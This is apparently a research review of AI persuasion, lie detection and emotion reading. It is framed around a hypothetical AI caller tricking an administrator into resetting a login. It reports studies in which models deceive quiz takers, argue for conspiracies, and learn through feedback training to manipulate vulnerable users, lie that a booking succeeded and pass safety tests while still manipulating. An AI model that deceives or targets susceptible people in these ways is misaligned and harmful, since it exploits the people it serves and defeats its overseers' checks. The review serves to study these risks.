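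If only one administrator in 20 is making an excuse, the caller should ignore the detector, because assuming everyone is telling the truth works 19.5% of the time and following the detector works 17%. A more sophisticated caller would allow for how rare excuses are and act only on very strong signs of lying. So a persuader can tolerate far more errors than a court, but gains from a weak detector only when lies are fairly common or mistakes do little harm.

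### What more capability could add

Even a very capable detector can only use differences that exist between recordings of lies and recordings of truths. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of lies that produce a recording *x*, and *q*(*x*) the share of truths that do. If lies and truths are equally common, the best possible rule is to call *x* a lie whenever *p*(*x*) is larger than *q*(*x*). Its accuracy is ½ + ¼ Σ|*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|, where Σ means adding up over all possible recordings.

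For example, suppose half the speakers are lying and a recording shows only whether each speaker paused before answering. If 60% of liars and 50% of truth-tellers pause, the rates of pausing and of not pausing each differ by 0.1 between the groups, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + ¼ × 0.2 = 55%. If both groups paused equally often, even a superintelligence could do no better than 50%.

The formula applies to everything in a recording, including combinations of cues that no researcher has thought of. Nobody knows what limit on accuracy it would give for real faces and voices. If a detector is right 60% of the time on new clips, the limit for those clips is probably at least about 60%.

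A more capable system could also raise the limit by obtaining better information. For example, it could check statements against emails and public records, or learn one person's own signs of lying over months, although an honest person may supply very few lies to learn from.

Keeping track of facts seems to make AI slightly better at detecting lies. When Kang and colleagues had the smaller version of GPT-4o keep notes on what each Werewolf player knew and had claimed, its accuracy on true and false claims rose from 39% to 42%. Its accuracy fell to 32% when they had it describe the speaker's face before judging.

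Choosing good questions could help more. Even on a first call, an AI could ask the administrator which manager has to approve the reset and check her answer against the company's staff directory. The interviews in which people are right more than 70% of the time show that a conversation can contain much more information than a typical laboratory clip. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to use that information, so a better model could improve a great deal on such interviews. It may gain much less from silent video of a stranger.

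## How persuasive AI is when it can only read text

In most of the lie detection tests, a speaker's words were more useful than their face. Almost all large experiments on AI persuasion use typed conversation, so their results show how persuasive AI can be without seeing or hearing the person.

According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), AI was at least as persuasive as people in some early studies and less persuasive in others, and differences in context explain much of this variation. The human persuaders often had no financial reason to try hard, as Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, so they may have been easy to beat.

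### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues gave humans a much better chance in the 2026 experiments where AI shifted opinions by about 14 points. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments were about British policy. Each participant discussed one of ten policy proposals with either a human or an AI, assigned at random, without knowing which. The two took turns typing, usually for about 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to persuade by providing information.

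| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
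| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | None | 13 to 14 points, depending on which experiments the estimate combines |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The top persuader in each expert group won £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

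Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each person was, and none matched the AI. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, so it could hide an exceptional person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. Of the people who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

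During the coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and check what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

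For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

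The exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more reliable. Much of that lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser.

The setting probably favoured the AI. Canvassers normally talk to people, and typing took away their voice and presence. No one could paste in prepared answers, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they were persuading. A doctor writing to her own patient might do much better than any of these experts.

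### Speed and quantity

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI persuaders take about 92 seconds per reply and kept their replies to an average of about 55 words.

The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was zero, and a gap of more than about 1.7 points in either direction is unlikely. The full-speed AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed one. So per word, AI was no more persuasive than a well-coached expert. The slowed AI wrote slightly more than the debaters in total because its conversations ran for more turns.

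Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it supplies more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness.

But the number of claims doesn't fully explain the tie. If 1.6 extra claims amounted to the reported 54% increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many, so it should have won if only the number of claims mattered. The debaters may have chosen better claims or presented them better. Long, instant replies may also help by leaving the reader less time to think of objections.

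In the invented video call, the AI would lose much of the advantage it has in text, because nobody can listen as fast as an AI can write. At a normal speaking speed of about 150 words a minute, one of its 294-word replies would take about two minutes to say, and the administrator would probably interrupt. But the AI would still never need to stop and think, and a voice might help it in ways that typing can't.

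### What makes one model more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes an AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models.

The researchers first looked at scale, measured by the computation used to train a model. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. But this pattern was clear only when they gave all the models the same post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, scale was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold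 increase in computation.

The researchers then post-trained models specifically to persuade:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a separate model on these to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive a possible reply would be.
3. At each turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked the one it rated highest.

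Choosing among draft replies in this way added 2.3 points for models that anyone can download. It raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading companies' models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter. The method resembles Rosenberg's feedback loop, except that it learned from thousands of other people and needed only text.

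The AI's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. An AI told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the person's moral values was less effective than that simple instruction, and so was deep canvassing, a method based on sympathetic conversation about personal experience. Fitting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also found a neutral assistant at least as persuasive as tailored ones.

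Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the 2025 study that an AI combining the best model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Such an AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. About 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

### Do the facts have to be true?

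Other experiments also suggest that people respond mainly to facts. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and an AI then argued against it. Their belief fell considerably. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) repeated the experiment, removing one feature at a time to see which ones mattered.

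With a GPT-4 model, average belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The drop was not detectably different when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, or when the AI only tried to inform them. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning, it told stories and appealed to people's feelings, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI systems canvass voters before national elections in Canada and Poland, and *Just the Facts* reports that those systems also became much less persuasive without factual claims.

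Halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs, which seems to conflict with the idea that persuasion depends on quantity. But the experiment could reliably detect only a loss of more than about half the effect. Slowing the AI in the contest with debaters reduced its effect by about 30%, and the conspiracy experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size. A few facts may also be enough to persuade a believer if they answer the reasons he gave.

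The same method works for false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue either for or against it. They used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to lie. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative. However, very large changes were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In that group, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the AI argued for it.

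GPT-4o's normal safeguards barely helped, because the standard version tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut plainly false claims from about 23% of the total to 6%, and the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

The 2025 political experiments seem to point the other way. An AI told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones. But the instruction increased its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps. The topics also differ. Most policy debates have real evidence on both sides, so an honest AI can find plenty to say, but it would soon run out of honest arguments that the moon landing was faked. The administrator's caller has the same problem. It needs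 her to believe that her manager has approved the reset, which is false, so accurate facts can't establish it.

Liu and colleagues studied deception of this kind with a quiz. People answered ten questions, each with two choices, and earned money for correct answers. A partner, either a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

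| Who tried to persuade them | Correct answers when steered right | Correct answers when steered wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| A paid human | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude's deception reduced the number of correct answers by about a fifth, even though people knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful. They still got most of those questions right. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which did not significantly outperform humans overall but was better at steering people towards wrong answers.

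Quiz takers often caught the AI when they already knew the answer, but people in political conversations rarely could. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of inaccurate claims a persuader made and whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This fits Mercier's view that people compare a message with what they already believe, which gives them little protection on an unfamiliar subject.

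### How long the effects last

The effects on conspiracy beliefs last longest. Costello and colleagues report that the fall in belief in the 2024 experiments was essentially unchanged two months later.

Political opinions return toward where they started much sooner. In the levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o. Five to ten months after the contest with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children received a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, they did not give detectably more than the control group.

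If a political effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months. About 14% of the AI's effect remained. So most of the effect probably fades early and a small part lasts much longer. However, these figures come from different studies, and the true remainder could be as low as 0.4 points. Reductions in conspiracy beliefs may last because few people later hear a rebuttal of the AI's facts, while people who follow politics hear the other side every week. None of these studies tested that explanation.

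A new conversation can also undo a harmful effect. After the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and used another AI to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. But someone has to know that a correction is needed, and a fraud victim would not get one until the fraud was discovered.

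Because the effects fade, an AI would have to keep talking to the same people to have a lasting influence on them. None of the political experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject accumulate.

The closest evidence comes from the quiz, where each person had the same partner for ten questions. Claude's success rate started about 13 points above that of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by about one point per question. Liu and colleagues found that Claude lost ground when it argued for wrong answers, but not significantly when it argued for right ones. Once people had clearly seen it argue for something false, they followed its advice 60% of the time, down from 73%. They did not react this way to human persuaders.

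This is a problem for an AI that lies often, but it does little to weaken the trusted adviser scenario, because that AI seldom lies.

### From an opinion to an act

Reporting a changed opinion in a survey takes no effort, but a manipulator usually wants people to do something. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

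AI can get people to act as well as agree. The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

Across 15 combinations of models and types of conversation, the AI's effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on signing it. Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support, but in the second experiment it was the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The best of the eight was to let the AI mix all the techniques, which included getting people to plan exactly how they would act and building up from small commitments to larger ones.

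With only 15 combinations, this result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, so opinions and actions may be more closely linked than they appear. However, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

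The administrator is more like a supporter. She has no opinion about login resets that the caller needs to change, and she already wants to help her colleagues. The caller only has to get her to help without checking who is asking. Experiments that measure changes of opinion may therefore be a poor guide to how vulnerable she is, and a model that does badly in them could still be good at fraud.

But a signature takes a minute, and participants in these experiments donated from bonuses of a few pounds at most, which they had only just received. The administrator could lose her job if she resets a login for an impostor. The experiments don't show how quickly AI's influence shrinks as the stakes rise. In the quiz, people who stood to lose money by being misled resisted on more than half of the questions, but they too had little to lose from a wrong answer.

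### Is there a ceiling?

These results weaken Mercier's prediction that AI will add little to persuasion. In ten or fifteen minutes of typed conversation with strangers, AI shifted opinions more than world-class debaters could, and the shift was large even among people who disagreed. Mercier also expected any gain to come mainly from tailoring messages to individuals, but tailoring has so far added little in political conversations.

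His point about attention holds up better. The participants were paid online volunteers who expected to read what their partner wrote. Most people would probably close a chat window if it popped up with a message about planning law. In the levers study, though, people could leave after two turns without losing any pay, and on average they stayed for seven. An AI that someone has already chosen to talk to may have less trouble keeping their attention than a political campaign does.

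The political issues also left plenty of room for change. For one set of conversations in the levers study, the researchers picked proposals with moderate support, and most of the 707 issues are central to few people's identity. Conspiracy theories are a tougher test. Costello and colleagues found that even among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, talking to GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 9.8 points more than a conversation about something else. The corresponding figure for less important theories was 14.7 points, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. So persuasion isn't confined to opinions that people hold lightly, although the most committed believers may not volunteer for online studies.

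None of this comes close to taking over a person's mind through text, which Yudkowsky claims a superhuman AI could do. Some writers call persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans "superpersuasion". In the experiment with coached debaters, the AI clearly beat them, shifting people's views about 40% more than they did, but most people who talked to it still ended up not far from where they began. Slightly more than half of those who opposed the policy at first still didn't support it afterwards.

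Measured persuasion has not risen sharply as models have improved. The most persuasive model in the levers study, a GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by 11.8 points, and the 2026 experiments, which used mostly newer models, found shifts of 13 to 14 points. This comparison is rough because the issues and participants differed. Models could also become more persuasive in ways that a single conversation about policy would not reveal, such as by waiting for the right moment.

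Reading time limits how much any AI can persuade people by adding more claims. In the contest with experts, the full-speed AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. On the logarithmic scale that fitted the results, each tripling of the number of claims adds roughly the same amount of persuasion, about four points judging by the difference between the slowed and full-speed AI. Tripling the claims again at the same density would mean 5,700 words and 24 minutes of reading. Another tripling would take more than an hour to read, and few people would finish. Beyond that point, a more capable AI would have to choose better claims instead of adding more, and it would need to know which ones the particular reader would find convincing.

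## Whether reading emotions and weaknesses makes persuasion stronger

A system with a camera and a microphone might read what a person feels or fears and choose its arguments to match. This would make it more persuasive only if it read people accurately and if the most persuasive message depended on what a person was feeling.

Detecting an emotion also doesn't necessarily reveal a weakness. The caller might correctly detect that the administrator is anxious without learning whether she fears her manager, a mistake or a late train home.

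### What a face reveals about a feeling

According to a long-standing theory, each emotion has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tested this on photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. The researchers coded the movements in each face, and participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific. The actors' faces varied too much for the other ten emotions to meet that standard.

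An expression is reliable if most people who feel the emotion make it, and specific if few other people do. As with detecting lies, when an emotion is rare, even a fairly good sign of it can produce mostly false alarms.

Actors want an audience to understand them, so natural expressions are probably even harder to read. But a photograph leaves out movement. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) argue in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* that people express emotions with the whole body, in ways that change from moment to moment and depend on the situation. A video call might therefore reveal more than a photograph.

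People may read less from faces than older tests suggested. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes studies in which researchers asked members of indigenous communities to name the emotion in a face in their own words. Their labels matched those of people from other cultures only on how pleasant and how intense the feeling was. Recognising those two qualities is often enough to pass a multiple-choice test. If the list contains only one intense, unpleasant emotion, a person can pick it without recognising anything more specific. The paper leaves open whether sensitive cameras could detect more than human eyes do.

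The best evidence that faces carry information about emotion comes from spontaneous reactions. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial response to a video was a very good predictor of the average feeling it produced. But individual responses varied a great deal, partly because people felt different things. Many expressions were also subtler in Japan.

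Averages can be this informative even if each face reveals very little. Suppose that one viewer's expression correlates at only 0.2 with how moving a video is. If everything else that affects viewers' faces is independent from one viewer to the next, the correlation for the average expression of *n* viewers is 1/√(1 + 24/*n*), or about 0.9 for 100 viewers. An advertiser who films a test audience could learn which version of an advertisement is more moving, but a caller has only one administrator to look at.

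### What emotion-reading products can do

Companies already sell systems that respond to emotion. New Atlas' *GPT-4 is 82% more persuasive than humans* describes a voice interface from Hume AI that tracks a speaker's emotional state from their tone of voice and adjusts its own tone to match. Other Hume models track facial expressions and movements. The article gives no accuracy figures for any of these systems and calls the tracking of facial expressions "fairly rudimentary". It dates from the product's launch, so later versions may be better.

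Any accuracy figure for an emotion-reading product would depend on how the correct answers were chosen. If the developer recorded actors, the correct answer is the emotion each actor tried to portray, and a high score shows that the system can recognize acted emotions. With natural speech, either the speaker or an onlooker has to label the emotion. A system trained on onlookers' guesses may learn to predict those guesses rather than what the speaker felt.

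Responding to emotion can still affect how much people trust a chatbot. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared customer-service chatbots that did and did not respond to emotion. The 30 participants found the emotion-sensitive chatbot more trustworthy and competent. It was no better at resolving their problems, though a study with so few people could easily have missed a modest improvement. Trust would help a manipulator, especially one that planned to become a trusted adviser.

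### Why personalisation helps in some experiments

Experiments on personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known or inferred about its recipient, can help estimate how much more persuasive an AI could become by reading someone. Researchers usually give the AI accurate information about the person. If that makes the AI only slightly more persuasive, a guess based on the person's face should help even less.

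Studies conflict on whether tailoring messages to the recipient makes them more persuasive. In a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, AI messages written to suit people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than AI messages that ignored the profile. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with the 2025 levers study, where personalisation added less than half a point. Jones and Bergen report that another 2024 study, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, found only a limited advantage from tailoring political messages to their recipients. Personalisation was also largely unnecessary in Lin and colleagues' experiments with voters, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

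The most widely reported result in favour of personalisation comes from Francesco Salvi and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university. They surveyed 820 people, who then held five-minute written debates with either a human or GPT-4. Some debaters received their opponent's gender, age, race, education, employment and political orientation, with instructions to use this information. New Atlas reports that GPT-4 with these details was 81.7% more effective than humans. Without them, GPT-4 was 21% more effective, a difference that could be due to chance.

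The 81.7% figure compares a personalised AI with a human, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. Dividing 1.817 by 1.21 suggests that the information made GPT-4 about 50% more effective, but this estimate is uncertain because the 21% figure is. The 81.7% also doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved. If it refers to odds, as such figures often do, then in a setting where humans brought 30% of their opponents closer to their view, the AI would have brought about 44%. Human debaters did worse with the information than without it, so knowing facts about someone does not automatically help.

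Akbulut and colleagues suggest that part of the conflict arises because researchers define and implement personalisation differently. A psychological profile might indicate which argument a person will like, but their age and gender may be of very little help in predicting this.

The format probably also affects how much a personal profile adds. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations with a 200-word message written by the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. Some of that gain may come from the extra text, but a conversation also lets the AI answer the objections a person raises. Even an "untailored" chatbot is therefore fitting its argument to the person, so a profile adds less than it would to a single message, which can't adapt in this way.

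A simple model shows why even accurate knowledge of a person may add little to persuasion. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people, and an argument moves someone by 12 points if it suits them and by 8 if it doesn't. An AI that picks arguments at random averages 10 points. If it identifies the person's kind correctly with probability *p*, it averages 12*p* + 8(1 − *p*). Its gain over picking at random is *D* × (*p* − ½), where *D* is the difference in effect between a suitable and an unsuitable argument, here 4 points. The gain is 0.4 points at 60% accuracy and only 2 points at perfect accuracy.

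If the unsuitable argument had no effect and the suitable one moved people by 20 points, reading people with 60% accuracy would add 2 points over choosing at random, and perfect accuracy would add 10. Reading people therefore helps most when they differ sharply in what persuades them. Arguments about planning law may affect most people in much the same way. Appeals to private fears probably vary more in their effect, but researchers can't ethically test the cruellest of them.

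### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In the experiments on personalisation, researchers told the AI to persuade people and gave it information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes a chatbot that was not told to persuade, but learned from simulated users' ratings whom to manipulate. In one setting, a small version of Llama played a therapist, and the users described a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs. After each round of ratings, the researchers retrained the model and had it talk to more users.

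Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice. A minority rewarded encouragement to do the harmful thing, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could use other differences between the two groups.

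The written clues were unusually clear, because real people rarely describe their character when they introduce themselves. If 2% of users are susceptible, and a cue is twice as common among them as among others, someone who shows the cue has only about a 4% chance of being susceptible. A cue ten times as common would raise that to about 17%. Weak signals such as a change in pitch would therefore be a poor way to identify susceptible users, while a user who types "you're the only one I can talk to" might be easier to identify.

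A real chatbot could also look for clues about a person. Jones and Bergen note that language models can ask questions, store the answers and use them to personalise later messages. The models can also pick up on a person's writing style.

The usual precautions worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training, up to three-quarters of the data. This hardly reduced the manipulation but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In another setting, a chatbot had to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users falsely that the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

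The conversations with these simulated users lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators on factual and coding questions. This supports the idea that models can learn to deceive people by seeking their approval, but the models could not have targeted particular evaluators if they knew nothing about them.

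### The effect of speaking

An AI that speaks might be more persuasive than one that types because a voice seems warmer or holds attention better, even if the AI cannot sense anything about the listener. Researchers testing a system that both speaks and listens could therefore mistake the effect of the voice for the benefit of reading people.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, found that speaking had a clear effect in one task. They had 576 Americans talk about sustainability with an animated character, type to a chatbot, or do neither. The four characters were a beluga whale, versions of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an ordinary woman. Before and after, participants chose between versions of four products with more or less packaging.

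Participants who talked to the ordinary woman chose an average of 0.4 more sustainable products, out of four, than those who typed to the chatbot. This is the fairest comparison, because the woman and the chatbot had similar instructions, a neutral identity and the same facts. The other characters' effects on this task did not differ significantly from hers. None of the conversations increased how much people were willing to donate to a climate cause or share climate information. Two months later, after some participants had repeated their conversation, only the people assigned to the whale still chose significantly more sustainable products than those who had had no conversation.

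The text chatbot had no effect on product choice, unlike the chatbots in most political experiments, so it may have been easy to beat. Participants also bought nothing. The spoken conversations added a voice, a picture and talking aloud together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents software that adds an animated face to a commercial voice AI, which researchers could use to compare the same voice with and without the face.

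OpenAI tested persuasion by voice in its safety report on GPT-4o, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o talked with participants about hypothetical party preferences, and its effect on their opinions was 65% as large as that of human speakers. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared. In later experiments, by contrast, AI was more persuasive in writing than human debaters and canvassers. GPT-4o was an older model, but speaking may also have removed AI's advantage of producing hundreds of words in a second. OpenAI tested written persuasion separately, with different topics and comparisons, so comparing the two tests can't isolate the effect of the voice.

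The sound of a voice can affect how persuasive particular messages are. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which AI agents phoned 4,300 people and tried to change their political views. The agents had the same instructions but used either a male or a female voice. Neither voice was more persuasive overall, but female voices were less persuasive for positions that conflicted with stereotypes about women.

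A system could also use a recording of someone's voice to make its own voice sound similar, without inferring anything about their emotions or fears. Nautilus reports a study in which people found voices similar to their own more persuasive. A scammer can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, which they could record during a short spam call. The administrator might find a caller who sounds like her slightly more convincing.

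Other research suggests the gains may be modest. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large experiments in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive in video than in text. In another experiment, adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. This is evidence against a large benefit from attentiveness, although listening kindly is different from searching for a weakness.

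An AI that talks with people aloud may not detect their tone of voice. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had 24 people hold spoken conversations with GPT-5. These conversations shifted their beliefs significantly more than conversations about unrelated topics did. But software turned each person's speech into text before GPT-5 replied, so its answers could not depend on a tremble or a rise in pitch. The result shows that AI can persuade people in spoken conversation, but the study did not test whether sensing how they speak makes it more persuasive.

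### An AI with access to a person's pulse

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI live data from people's bodies. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of the conversations, the AI received the measurements for each turn. The participants did not learn about this until halfway through the session.

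Before they knew, participants rated the AI's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions also shifted 0.57 points further towards the AI's position, on a seven-point scale, when it received the signals. People moved at least one point towards the AI's position in 25 of 47 conversations with signals and in 12 of 46 without.

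On a 100-point scale, 0.57 points would be about 9.5. That would be twice the entire effect of the ordinary human persuaders in the 2026 contest, and far more than personalisation added in the levers study. The experiment was too small to establish an effect of that size, and its results are compatible with anything from about 1 to 18 points. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it.

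A more serious problem is that Wei and colleagues changed two things at once. When they gave the AI the signals, they also instructed it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. In the other conversations, it had neither the signals nor these instructions. The instructions alone might have made the AI more persuasive by changing how it argued, even if it inferred nothing true about the person.

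The AI did argue differently when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. People may simply have found statements more convincing than questions. If so, a developer could get the same benefit without a headset by telling the AI to ask fewer questions.

A preliminary test makes it less likely that the instructions alone explain the result. Wei and colleagues asked four researchers to judge whether the AI's replies were adapting to an emotion. The researchers said yes in 99.6% of judgements when the AI had both the signals and the instructions, and in 15% when it had the instructions alone. So the signals changed what the AI wrote. But the researchers did not check whether the AI had identified the emotion correctly, so signals from a different person might have changed the replies just as much.

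After participants learned about the sensing, they rated the AI as less persuasive, and the difference between the conversations with and without signals shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. This could mean that a warning protects people, but the warning always came before the third conversation, so boredom or tiredness could also have caused the drop. How much participants' opinions moved did not clearly change, and one participant who knew about the sensing still could not tell how the AI used the signals.

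The experiment supports Rosenberg's idea that a system could adapt to a person's reactions without their noticing, but it did not test the signals that the administrator's caller would have. It used a pupil sensor that updates 120 times a second, which a work laptop lacks, and Wei and colleagues did not give the AI tone of voice or facial expressions. None of the experiments described here compared an AI that received someone's tone and expressions with the same AI given only their words.

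### An experiment that would isolate reading

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to three groups. Everyone would talk to the same AI, with the same voice and face, in front of the same camera. In the first group, the AI would receive the person's live signals. In the second, it would receive recorded signals from somebody else and treat them as live. In the third, it would receive only a transcript. The AI would get the same instructions to adapt to the person in every group, which would avoid the main problem in Wei and colleagues' study.

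Comparing people whose AI received their own signals with people whose AI received someone else's would show the value of accurate information about the person, since both AIs would adapt to signals equally. Comparing the AI that received another person's signals with the one that received only words would show the effect of having any signals at all, for example if they made the AI sound more confident. Comparing the AI that received the person's own signals with the one that received only words would show the practical benefit of adding a camera and microphone.

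These invented results, in points of opinion change, show why the experiment needs all three groups:

| Own signals | Another person's signals | Words only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 10 | Reading the person correctly makes the AI more persuasive |
| 14 | 14 | 10 | Having signals improves how the AI argues, whoever they come from |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | False signals mislead the AI, and true ones add nothing to the words |
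| 10 | 10 | 10 | The signals make no detectable difference |

The first two rows would look identical without the group that received another person's signals. In the third row, using people's own signals gave a result three points higher than using someone else's, which would look like evidence that reading people strengthens persuasion if there were no words-only group.

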